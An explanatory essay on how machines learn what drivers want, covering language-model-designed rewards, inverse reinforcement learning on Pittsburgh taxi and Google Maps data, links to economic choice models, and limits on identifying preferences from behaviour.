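People find it easier to describe good driving than to put numbers on it, so several groups now have a language model turn the description into a reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the goal of winning races in the video game while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each round, the model wrote ten rewards as code, and the system trained drivers on five of them. A second model, which could also read images, compared the drivers in pairs and picked the best. A researcher then commented on that driver in ordinary language, and the next round began.

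After four rounds, all ten runs produced a driver that kept its collisions and time off the track within the limits set by GT Sophy, Sony's expert-designed racing agent. Three of the ten also finished higher than GT Sophy on average. When a language model replaced the human commentator, only three of ten runs stayed within the limits.

The language model was better at choosing attributes than at weighting them. When the researchers retuned the weights, its rewards became almost perfectly correlated with the best one it had written, which suggests that the rewards had measured much the same things. The system used the alignment coefficient to discard bad rewards before training, but the coefficient became reliable only after about 100 comparisons, and no run collected more than 40.

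Language models also make some familiar mistakes when they write rewards. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small puzzles in which an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles collecting points and solved the puzzle only about 5% of the time. On that puzzle, rewards written in one attempt led to an average success rate of 58%. When the model also received the results of short test runs and a list of common faults to avoid, the average rose to 98%. Part of the gain came from the list. When the researchers gave it to the model from the start, they found no statistically reliable benefit from the later corrections, even with the stronger Claude Opus 5.

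Engineers can also have a language model judge the driving instead of writing a formula. Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, told two small language models to put safety first but keep to about 30 metres per second when it was safe. When one of them controlled a simulated car, it avoided collisions in 94% of runs on one road but averaged only about 20.5 metres per second. A car trained on an ordinary reward avoided collisions in 79% of runs and averaged about 26.4 metres per second. Using the language models to score a car's moves during training gave results between these two. Larger models may well follow such instructions better, but the researchers never specified how much speed a given reduction in risk was worth.

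*DriveReward* (2026) trains a model specifically for this kind of judging, using camera images and written instructions. Its judgements can reflect things that nobody has managed to put in a formula, but the weight given to each goal is no longer written down where an engineer could inspect it.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) combines two rewards, one from written safety rules (weighted 0.3) and one from a model trained on people's moral judgements (weighted 0.7). The paper calls the safety rules "hard" constraints, but in a weighted sum a high enough score from the learned model can outweigh them. The engineers still had to choose the weights.

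If engineers learned the weights from people, they wouldn't have to guess them, but Knox and colleagues warn that nobody can fully check a learned reward without already knowing the right one. They recommend testing learned rewards the same way as hand-written ones, starting with whether a crash scores higher than staying parked.

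## How can a machine infer trade-offs from the routes people drive?

A driver who takes two minutes longer to stay on the main road reveals a little about what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses such choices, recorded over thousands of drives, to estimate how much weight people give to each attribute of a route. A researcher lists the attributes that might matter and makes an assumption about how people choose. A program then adjusts the weights until the routes it predicts resemble the ones people drove.

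Google has applied the method to a map of the whole world. The resulting model predicts routes better than assuming everyone takes the fastest one, but a good part of the improvement comes from correcting the map rather than from learning what drivers want.

### Describing a route in numbers

The program needs the roads represented as a network. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) divided the roads around Pittsburgh into more than 300,000 segments, with about 900,000 ways of passing from one segment to the next. A drive is then a chain of segments that ends at the destination. The researchers assumed that the weights stay the same even when the destination changes, so they could learn from all the trips together.

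They described each segment by its road type, speed and number of lanes, and each movement at a junction as straight, left, right, hard left or hard right. Adding these up along a route gives 22 totals, such as the miles of interstate and the number of left turns. The value of the route is the weighted sum of its totals, as in the airport passenger's reward function. The weights apply to kinds of road rather than particular roads, so the program can also calculate a value for a street that nobody in the data has driven down.

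### Reading weights from percentages

If the program assumed that drivers always take the best route, a few odd detours could leave it with no sensible weights that explain the data. Ziebart and colleagues instead used a *noisy-choice model*, which assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always, with odds that depend on the difference in value. Their formula is

P(route) = exp(value of the route) / sum of exp(value) over all possible routes,

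where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Two routes of equal value are equally likely. A route that is one unit better is about 2.7 times as likely. When there are only two routes, A and B, the formula simplifies to

ln(share choosing A / share choosing B) = value of A − value of B.

Suppose drivers choose between two routes with the same number of turns, and 73% take the one that is 5 minutes faster. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1.0, 5 minutes are worth about one unit, and one minute about 0.2. We can't infer from these choices how much drivers mind turns, because both routes have the same number.

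In a second pair, one route takes 3 minutes longer but has 6 fewer turns, and 60% of drivers take it. Since ln(0.60 / 0.40) is about 0.4, the slower route is 0.4 units better overall. At 0.2 units a minute, its three extra minutes make it 0.6 units worse, so avoiding six turns must make it 1.0 units better. Each turn therefore makes a route about 0.17 units worse, the same as about 50 extra seconds of driving.

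The 50 seconds is easier to interpret than the 0.2, because the size of the weights also depends on how consistently people choose. Another group might feel the same about turns but pay less attention, so that only 62% take the faster route in the first pair and 55% take the route with fewer turns in the second. Their weights would be half as large, at about 0.1 for a minute and 0.08 for a turn, but they would still accept about 50 seconds of extra driving to avoid a turn.

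### Adjusting the weights until the averages match

A real network has far too many routes and attributes for this arithmetic, so the program starts from a guess and improves it. For each attribute, it compares the average total on the real routes with the average on the routes it predicts for the same starting points and destinations:

new weight = old weight + step × (real average − predicted average)

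The step is a small number that keeps the weight from overshooting. In the first pair of routes above, 27% of drivers spend 5 extra minutes, so the real average is 1.35 extra minutes. If the program starts with a weight of −0.1 per minute, it predicts that 38% will take the slower route, for an average of 1.89. The predicted drivers are too slow, so a minute has to count for more. With a step of 0.1, the new weight is

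−0.1 + 0.1 × (1.35 − 1.89) = −0.154.

The next two rounds give −0.177 and −0.188, and the corrections shrink as the weight approaches −0.2. The program adjusts all the weights this way at the same time. Ziebart and colleagues used a variant that multiplies the weights instead of adding to them, but it stops at the same point, where the averages match. On a road map, where a turn always leads to the same street, the program can't get stuck at a second-best solution.

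A model can match a driver's averages without behaving sensibly. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) gives an example. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drove in circles for 136 miles and crossed 12 bridges. The noisy-choice formula excludes such solutions because it spreads probability over routes more evenly than any other way of matching the averages. This property is known as maximum entropy.

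Abbeel and Ng had already proved that if the driver's reward really is a weighted sum of the listed attributes, a program that matches the driver's averages for those attributes earns the same total reward as the driver, even if its weights are wrong. This guarantee is useful for imitating drivers on the roads where the researchers recorded them.

The formula still requires a sum over every possible route, and a city has too many to list. The program avoids listing them by working backwards from the destination and giving each segment a score that summarises all the ways of finishing the trip from there. The scores determine how likely a driver is to take each turn at a junction. The program then works forwards from the start to calculate how often drivers can be expected to use each segment, and those frequencies give the predicted averages.

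### What Pittsburgh's taxi drivers preferred

Ziebart and colleagues recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving by 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained the program on a fifth of the rest and tested it on the other 7,403 trips. Each model predicted the route from only the start and destination.

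| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips with at least 90% of distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Weights that make the driver's route beat the others by a clear margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Noisy choice at each junction, then the best route onwards | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Noisy choice among whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The learned weights predicted about ten more trips in every hundred than the fastest-route model. That model was a fairly weak baseline because it calculated travel times from each road's speed category, without accounting for traffic. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning which kinds of road are slower than their category implies, which reflects Pittsburgh's traffic rather than drivers' preferences. The program also learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment, which counts against routes made up of many short streets.

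All 25 drivers shared one set of weights, which limits how well any such model can do. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* also reports a survey of 21 students who drove regularly in the city. They were shown maps of familiar trips and asked which route they would take in six situations, such as the morning rush hour or just after snow. The map of the trip they knew best had seven routes, and no more than eight students preferred the same one in any situation. Only six students kept to one route in all six situations. Four commercial route planners suggested three different routes for that trip. Eight of the students liked exploring unfamiliar areas when driving, and nine tried to avoid it.

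The researchers wanted to recommend good routes, but they tested only predictions because the quality of a recommendation is hard to assess.

### Google Maps

Fifteen years later, Google used the same approach on a much larger scale. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) describes training on 110 million trips in a road network of about 200 million segments. The average drive was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 segments. The attributes included predicted travel time, distance, surface, speed limit, road type and changes of street name.

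At this scale, considering every possible route for every trip takes too much computing. The researchers therefore use a method called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, which models only nearby choices in detail. From each point on a real trip, the program applies the noisy-choice model to the next few segments, say ten. Beyond those, it assumes that the driver takes the single best route to the destination, which an ordinary route-finding program can calculate quickly. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, compares this to the way people plan the next hour carefully and the next five years only in outline.

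The main benefit of this shortcut is speed. With a horizon of ten segments, training ran 70% faster than with the full noisy-choice model. Accuracy hardly changed. In nine test cities, the best version matched 50.3% of drives exactly and the full model matched 50.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

After training, Google can store one number for each road segment and search for the best route in the usual way. The same numbers work for every destination, which is a practical reason to learn a reward function instead of training a system to imitate drivers turn by turn. The researchers also considered an easier design that would only re-rank the five or so routes Google Maps already suggests, but they rejected it because the route people drove was often not among them.

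The results below are for driving worldwide. An exact match means the suggested and real routes share every segment. Overlap is the number of segments the two routes share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Suggested route | Exact matches | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest by predicted time | 38.9% | 65.4% |
| Fastest, with hand-set penalties | 42.8% | 69.1% |
| Learned weights | 49.6% | 72.1% |

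The 2023 preprint gives the same figures as the published paper. Engineers had hand-tuned the penalties in the second row, which are for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Google describes the result as an improvement of about 16%, which is the relative increase from that row's 42.8 to 49.6. The learned weights matched about seven more trips in every hundred. Average overlap rose by only three percentage points, so many of the new exact matches probably replaced suggestions that were already close.

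Google also reports a 24% gain for scooters, mopeds and other two-wheelers. The researchers had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so that figure appears to come from the nine test cities, where exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

### How much of Google's gain is preference?

The final model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of which are adjustments to single road segments. In the nine cities, a neural network that used only general attributes such as surface and speed limit raised exact matches for driving from 42.7% to 46.3%. Adding a separate adjustment for each segment raised them to 50.3%, so slightly more than half of the total improvement came from information about particular places.

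Some of those adjustments correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a large gate, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour down a narrow road. But the gate is almost never closed and people drove through it, so the program made that segment much more attractive. In Spokane, it made a road less attractive because the map listed it as drivable although posts blocked it.

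These corrections improve the suggested routes, and drivers in Nottingham surely benefit, but the correction there doesn't mean that they like gates. A segment's adjustment might equally reflect a pleasant view, a bad surface or a junction where it is hard to turn out, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. Adjustments to existing segments also don't help with new roads, and the researchers found that models trained in one region usually predicted less well in another.

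The trips may also partly reflect the app's own advice, because Google collected them while people were using its turn-by-turn navigation. In the worked example, 73% of drivers took the faster route, which made a minute worth 0.2 units. Suppose that 40% of the drivers were following an app that recommended the faster route. Of the 60% who chose for themselves, 55% (33 out of 60) took the faster route. Since ln(0.55 / 0.45) is about 0.2, five minutes are worth 0.2 units to them, and one minute is worth 0.04, a fifth of the original estimate.

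Even so, the true gain could be larger than Google's 16%. If the version with hand-set penalties was close to what the app was recommending at the time, drivers who followed its recommendations would have made that version look better than it was. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that the program will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even after careful filtering. Barnes also mentions "intuitive wins" in live experiments with Google Maps users, but gives no figures for them.

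### The same formula in economics

In 1987 the economist John Rust extended McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices, where each decision affects what is possible later. Economists call such models *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust show that these models correspond closely to IRL.

Let Q be the value of taking a particular turn, including everything the driver can expect afterwards. Both fields arrive at

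P(turn) = exp(Q / σ) / sum of exp(Q / σ) over the available turns,

where σ measures the noise. When σ is close to zero, the driver nearly always takes the best turn. The worked example set σ to 1.

Economists derive this formula by assuming that drivers have reasons the researcher cannot see, such as a letter to post or a radio report of an accident. They represent these reasons by adding a random amount to the value of each turn, and assume that the driver always picks the turn with the highest total. If the random amounts are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the proportion of drivers who take each turn.

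The usual derivation in machine learning has no hidden reasons. It assumes that a person maximises her reward plus a bonus, equal to σ times the entropy of her choices, for spreading her choices evenly. The probabilities are identical. So is the value of arriving at a junction, which in both cases is

V = σ × ln(sum of exp(Q / σ)).

The link to whole routes is also exact, provided that each turn leads where the map says, later parts of the route count as much as earlier ones, and the driver is certain to arrive eventually. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) multiply the probabilities of all the turns along a route. The values of the junctions in between cancel out, leaving the formula that Ziebart and colleagues used. Transport economists introduced their own version for roads, *recursive logit*, in 2013. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement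 learning approach to route choice modeling*, point out that recursive logit and Ziebart-style IRL differ mainly in how they are computed. Recursive logit solves a set of linear equations, whereas the IRL method repeats an approximate calculation until the result settles.

The estimation is also the same. Economists usually look for the weights that make the observed routes as probable as possible, as *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) describes. When a route's value is a weighted sum of its attributes, those weights make the average attributes of the predicted routes match those of the observed routes.

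### What the noise stands for

The two derivations predict the same behaviour but can lead to different advice. In the first worked pair, 27% of drivers took the route that was five minutes slower. A navigation app that moved them to the faster route would make them worse off if they had good reasons that the researcher could not see, but would save them five minutes if they weren't paying attention. Rawat and Rust, who come from economics, doubt that people care about randomness for its own sake. They also mention a third explanation, from the economists Matějka and McKay, that people stop before they are sure which option is better because finding out takes effort.

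The formula for V also makes a choice between two equally good routes worth more than either route alone. Suppose two routes each take 20 minutes, and each minute lowers a route's value by 0.2. Each route is worth −4, but the choice between them is worth −4 + ln 2, or about −3.3, the same as a single route of about 16.5 minutes. This is reasonable if one road suits the driver on some days and the other on others, but absurd if the routes differ only in which side of a small square they pass.

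The same problem affects the predictions. Ziebart and colleagues discuss a map with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. Their formula gives each route a probability of one third. A model that applies the noise separately at each junction, and uses only the best route onwards, gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the other two. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a fault, partly because the probabilities change for the return journey. But if the two overlapping routes differ by only one block, most drivers would see just two options, and 50%, 25% and 25% would be more accurate.

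Transport economists have long corrected for overlap between routes, for instance by lowering the value of a route that shares much of its length with others. These corrections usually require a list of the routes a driver might consider, and *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) calls building that list a key methodological challenge. Recursive logit and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) don't need this list, but in their basic form they treat nearly identical routes as separate choices.

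### Recent results

In *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026) assume that every driver takes the route she minds least, and that drivers differ in how much they mind each road. A neural network estimates this from the traffic, the time and place of the trip, and how the driver has braked and accelerated in the past.

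On 131,792 trips in three districts of Seoul, the model's predicted routes for test trips had an average overlap of 0.666 with the real ones. Five older models scored between 0.422 and 0.533. The size of the lead is uncertain because the researchers had to score the models in different ways. For two of the older models, they averaged the overlap over ten candidate routes, which probably lowered the scores. For two others, they drew thirty routes at random and counted only the best, which must have raised the scores.

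Zhao and Liang's method was one of the two that had this advantage, but in Seoul it still scored only 0.445, below a conventional model that scored 0.527. In their own tests on taxi trips in Shanghai, Zhao and Liang had found that it predicted routes better than the conventional economic models, even for destinations that were not in the training data. A method that performs best in one city, on one measure, may therefore not perform best in another.

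Doubling the cost of every road leaves the lowest-cost route unchanged, so the trips alone cannot determine the scale of the costs. Kim and colleagues therefore added a penalty that keeps perceived costs close to measured travel times. Without it, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.505, a larger drop than from removing any other part of the system. Much of the method's success thus depends on the assumption that drivers' perceptions stay near the measured times.

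The perceived costs are also hard to interpret. If the network gives a road a high cost for one driver, she may dislike the road or wrongly believe that it is slow. Telling her the true travel time would change her route only in the second case. The researchers assumed that drivers knew current travel times. The trips came from a navigation company, and the researchers could not tell which drivers had been following its directions.

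Information on driving style made little difference. Without it, the overlap fell from 0.666 to 0.660. The fall was larger, from 0.835 to 0.801, on trips where people had used many different routes between the same two places. But braking and acceleration are a crude guide to which roads someone prefers, and the researchers had no data on age, income or the purpose of the trip. Other systems learn from each person's own routes. *GenMRP* (2026), which describes a system for personalised navigation, cites earlier work that summarised each user's preferences by the ratios of time, distance and fuel on past trips.

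Tran and colleagues recommend splitting the reward into two parts. One is a weighted sum of attributes such as time and tolls, whose weights a person can read and check. The other is a neural network that accounts for whatever the sum misses, with limits that stop it from also accounting for what the sum should cover. They also advise researchers not to represent everything as a preference. A closed road should be left off the map, because even a very large penalty leaves it available as a choice. Dropping a child at school should be treated as a commitment rather than as evidence that the driver likes the street outside.

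Researchers found that language models predict which means of transport people choose about as well as other methods when there are few training examples, but compare less well as the data grow. The researchers do not treat the models' explanations of those choices as evidence of what travellers value.

Tran and colleagues reviewed the field and found good evidence that these methods can work on large networks and reconstruct incomplete trips. They found much less evidence about what happens after a real change, such as a new toll or a road closure, the kind of test McFadden's team faced with BART. The tests in Pittsburgh, Seoul and Google Maps all used trips from the same period as the training data, or from within the same two weeks, so none tested whether the learned weights hold in new conditions.

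## Does behaviour settle what a person wants, and does the answer carry over?

Suppose a driver takes a 24-minute road to work every day, although another road takes 20. She may like the slower road because it is quiet. She may care only about time but wrongly believe that the faster road is closed. Or she may have taken the slower road on her first day and never thought about it again. Her trips fit all three explanations equally well, and so would a thousand more of the same trips. But the explanations predict different choices once something changes:

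| Why she takes the slower road | A noisy 21-minute road opens | A quiet 22-minute road opens | A friend tells her the fast road is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes quiet | Stays | Switches | Stays |
| She thinks the fast road is closed | Switches | Switches | Switches |
| Habit | Stays | Stays | Stays |

Researchers call this a problem of *identifiability*, or whether even unlimited data could single out one reward function. Behaviour never singles one out without assumptions about the person. With reasonable assumptions, it can be enough to rank the options people had when researchers recorded their behaviour. The ranking is much less reliable when conditions change.

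### What choices leave open

A reward of zero everywhere can explain any behaviour. If no route earns anything, all routes are equally good, so any choice the driver makes is the best available. The noisy-choice model excludes this explanation in most cases, because with zero reward it predicts that people split evenly between the options. For example, if 73% of drivers choose one road over another, the reward cannot be zero for both roads under this model.

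The noisy-choice model still cannot separate the scale of the reward from the noise. A driver who loses 0.2 units of value per minute and has a noise level of 1 makes the same choices as her neighbour, who loses 2 units per minute and has a noise level of 10. This does no harm when a system serves only one of them, but it matters if they share a taxi, because her neighbour may care ten times as much about saving a minute and their past trips would not show it.

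A third gap comes from the safe hints that designers can add to a reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the current situation, s′ is the next one and Φ assigns a number to each situation. These hints leave the best behaviour unchanged, so an observer cannot tell from a driver's behaviour whether her own reward contains such a term. Suppose she loses one point per minute on a 34-minute drive through a market square, with γ = 1, Φ = 10 in the square and Φ = 0 everywhere else. The extra term adds 10 points when she reaches the square and subtracts 10 when she leaves, so the trip is worth −34 with or without it. She may love arriving at the square and hate leaving it, or she may not care about it at all. The difference would show only if she could end a trip there, for example because her office moved to the square.

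Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, describe another way behaviour can fail to settle what a person wants, which arises when outcomes are uncertain. A road might have a level crossing that is closed at random half the time. One driver loses 20 points whenever she takes the road. Another loses 10 points if the crossing is open and 30 if it is closed. Both lose 20 on average, so they use the road equally often.

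If the noisy-choice model is correct and the noise level is known, only these last two gaps remain. Neither affects how the person would rank any two ways of behaving in the same environment, so unlimited data would be enough to rank everything she could do there. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best option can learn less, because two reward functions can agree about the best route and disagree about the second-best. Occasional mistakes show the observer which of the other routes a driver minds least.

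### Preferences or irrationality?

These results assume that the driver is trying to get what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer could conclude without this assumption. It describes a person as a reward function combined with a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. It also supposes that the observer can already predict what she would do in every situation.

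Even this observer could not work out her reward, because every possible reward fits her behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. The driver on the slower road might be any of these people:

- She likes quiet and plans well.
- She wants nothing and takes the slower road regardless.
- At each junction, she wants only to make the turn that she does in fact make.
- She hates quiet and reliably chooses what she hates most.

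The fourth explanation reverses both the reward and the planner of the first, so it predicts the same behaviour. Watching her in more cities would not exclude it, because she could be choosing what she wants least in every city. Choosing the wrong explanation could also do serious harm, because whatever a system does on her behalf, some reward that fits her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

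Most people would reject the last three explanations as far-fetched and prefer the simplest one that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the driver's behaviour. The explanation that she wants nothing needs little more than that, so it is among the shortest possible. A sensible explanation is longer because it also has to specify how strongly each bias affects her. In one experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need numbers for many such effects. Choosing the shortest program therefore favours an explanation that doesn't reveal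 what she wants.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to rule out the exact opposite of a sensible one, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs to the program. This part of the argument is close to a proof and holds in any reasonable programming language. The claim that sensible explanations must be longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that the order of questions can change a person's judgement.

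People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. By the same argument, they can't have learned to do this from behaviour alone, so they must already share some assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine given a small set of such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

### What modest assumptions restore

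It helps a great deal to assume that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't. This assumption rules out the driver who hates quiet and the one who wants nothing, but it doesn't separate a liking for quiet from a false belief about the fast road. To tell those apart, researchers need to find out what the driver believes or watch her in other conditions.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showing that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. The level crossing shows how. Let a be the value of the road when the crossing is open and b its value when the crossing is closed. While the crossing is closed half the time, researchers can infer the road's average value from how often people choose it over an ordinary road:

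0.5a + 0.5b = −20.

Many pairs of numbers satisfy this equation. Now suppose that the railway runs more trains, so the crossing is closed 80% of the time, and the road's average value falls to −26:

0.2a + 0.8b = −26.

Only a = −10 and b = −30 satisfy both equations. The researchers can now predict that the road would be worth −29 if the crossing were closed 95% of the time. If drivers didn't mind waiting, the value would have stayed at −20.

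This works only if the drivers know about the extra trains. If they don't, they will keep choosing the road as often as before, and the researchers will wrongly conclude that a closed crossing doesn't bother them.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

*Misspecification* is a learner's wrong assumption about how people choose or which options they saw. Some of it is unavoidable because no simple formula describes human choice exactly, so it matters how much harm a small mistake can do.

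Skalse and Abate showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that a mistake about the noise level does no harm, because it scales all the inferred weights together and leaves the ranking unchanged. In 2024 they found that mistakes about how people discount the future, or about what people's actions lead to, are much worse. Even a tiny mistake of either kind can lead to a reward that has almost nothing to do with the true one.

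Suppose a system assumes that a driver values each step of her trip at 0.99 times the step before, when the true figure is 0.98. It might infer that she gains 990 points on entering the market square and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. Under the system's assumption these cancel, since 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0, so the system cannot use her trips to rule this reward out. But at her real discount rate, each visit to the square gains 990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 points. A taxi that planned her trips with this reward and her real discount rate would make detours through the square. If the inferred numbers were ten times as large, each visit would gain 100 points.

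A mistake about the environment can do similar damage. If researchers think the level crossing is closed half the time when the true figure is 80%, they will misjudge how much drivers mind waiting.

An engineer who saw 990 points for entering a square would probably reject the reward. Skalse and Abate analyse the worst case, in which a method fails if even one strange reward fits the data. They accept that researchers might avoid the problem by allowing only certain kinds of reward. The Pittsburgh taxi model, for example, had only 22 attributes, none for a particular square, so it could not have learned the 990-point reward. The restriction helps only if the person's true reward is among those the researchers allow.

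Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny error in the recorded behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. If a driver takes the quiet road on 501 days out of 1,000, the noisy-choice model implies that she slightly prefers it, but if she takes it on 499 days, the model implies the opposite. Someone so close to indifferent usually loses little if the model gets her preference wrong. The error would matter more if she had a strong preference but hardly paid attention when she chose.

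Better models of human behaviour do help AI systems infer what people want. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who built several known biases into simulated choices. Wrong assumptions about the biases caused large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the assumptions improved. Researchers have also adapted inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to people who dislike risk and to people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them, but ran into serious practical difficulties.

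### Options that people never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had in mind. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

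The same mistake can lead a system to infer the opposite of what a driver prefers. Suppose she dislikes turns and knows two equally fast routes, one with 12 turns and one with 16. She takes the one with 12. The system's list of the routes she considered leaves out the one with 16 turns and includes two she doesn't know about, with 2 and 4 turns. Her route has the most turns on that list, so the system infers that she likes turns.

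Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulations. A robot watched demonstrations on four grids that contained lava and a goal, and inferred how much the demonstrator minded lava and delay. They compared five kinds of mismatch between the options the demonstrator had and those the robot assumed, with 24 cases of each. The median loss was zero for all five kinds, so the mismatch often changed what the robot inferred without making its behaviour worse.

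Among the exceptions, the largest losses came when each list had options the other lacked and only the robot's list had the best option, as in the example with the turns. These losses could be ten times the maximum for the most similar kinds of mismatch.

In another simulation, the demonstrator considered only paths that ended at the goal, as a person might on hearing the word "goal". The robot also considered a path that avoided lava but never reached the goal. When the demonstrator took a long path through lava, the robot wrongly assumed that she had considered the safer path and rejected it, and this one error led it to learn a badly wrong reward.

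Real lists of routes have similar faults. The best route-listing program in the Minneapolis study found only 44% of the routes people drove to work. When a driver takes a route that is missing from the list, the system can detect that the list is wrong and fall back on a cautious default. But it gets no such signal when the list includes routes the driver has never heard of.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

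Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act close to their best. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead assume only a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short. They keep only the rewards that are consistent with all the limits. Each additional demonstrator can narrow this set but never widen it.

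The airport routes from the first section show how this works. One passenger takes the ring road, which has 44 minutes of driving and 6 turns, instead of the back streets, which have 40 minutes and 24 turns. Let w be the number of minutes that a turn is worth. If her choice is at most one minute worse than the best one, then

44 + 6w ≤ 40 + 24w + 1,

so w is at least 1/6 of a minute, or 10 seconds. Another passenger with the same preferences takes a 30-minute route with 10 turns instead of a 33-minute route with 4. If his choice is also at most one minute worse than the best,

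30 + 10w ≤ 33 + 4w + 1,

so w is at most 2/3 of a minute, or 40 seconds. Either passenger may have made a mistake, but together they show that a turn is worth between 10 and 40 seconds.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that this method can recover the right set of rewards even if none of the demonstrators behaves almost perfectly, as long as their behaviour is varied enough. They also construct cases in which the noisy-choice approach keeps making the same error because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often.

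The method depends on knowing how large the allowance should be. With an allowance of five minutes instead of one, the first passenger's choice would fit even a w of zero and reveal almost nothing. If the allowance is too small, the method may discard the true reward. A reward that is the same everywhere fits any behaviour and so remains in the set, which means the researchers need further rules for choosing a useful reward.

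### Learning from people who are still learning

A commuter in a new city tries several routes before she settles on one, so her early trips reflect both what she wants and what she doesn't yet know. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from the choices of someone like her. Their first model describes a no-regret learner, a person whose average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero.

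The observer can then find out which option is best for the person by assuming each day that her choice the day before was the best one. In the simplest setting, where the same options are available every time, the total loss from doing this is at most one unit more than the limit on what the person loses while learning.

No method is guaranteed to find how much better the best option is than the others. If the commuter tries three routes and then takes the ring road every day, each of the other two might be one minute worse for her or ten. This matters when the ring road closes, because the system then has to choose between the two routes she stopped using long ago.

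An observer can learn more in the second model, where the person's choices gradually approach the noisy-choice formula. She still takes the other routes now and then, and how often she takes them shows how much she minds them. This works because the researchers assume her remaining mistakes follow a known pattern.

A study of taxi drivers in Shenzhen, China, shows what can happen when a system treats learning as a change in taste. In *DHPA*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to estimate how drivers chose where to look for passengers. They divided the city into 1,158 grid cells and assigned each driver weights for ten attributes, such as distance from home, traffic and the number of pickups nearby. They compared the weights for July 2016 with those for the following five months.

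The researchers started with drivers who were among the 3,000 most efficient earners in both months they compared. Of these, they studied the 200 whose hourly earnings rose most, 200 whose earnings hardly changed and the 200 whose earnings fell most. For the drivers whose earnings rose, the weights for traffic and pickups changed significantly after more than three months, but those for distance from home and working hours did not. None of the weights changed significantly for the drivers with steady earnings. For those whose earnings fell, many weights rose and fell with no clear trend.

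Pan and colleagues call these weights preferences, but they also attribute the changes to drivers learning where to find passengers, light traffic and longer trips. The drivers who improved probably wanted higher earnings all along and got better at earning more. A company that treated the July weights as what these drivers wanted would have helped them repeat their earlier mistakes. The evidence is limited because the drivers whose earnings changed most were always likely to be the ones whose behaviour changed, and the study cannot show that the new habits caused the higher earnings.

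### Familiar roads and new ones

On familiar roads, an ambiguous reward can still serve a driver well, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds even when the reward weights are wrong. Skalse and Abate similarly point out that the true reward matters little if the aim is only to imitate someone. For finding out what she wants, however, it matters a great deal.

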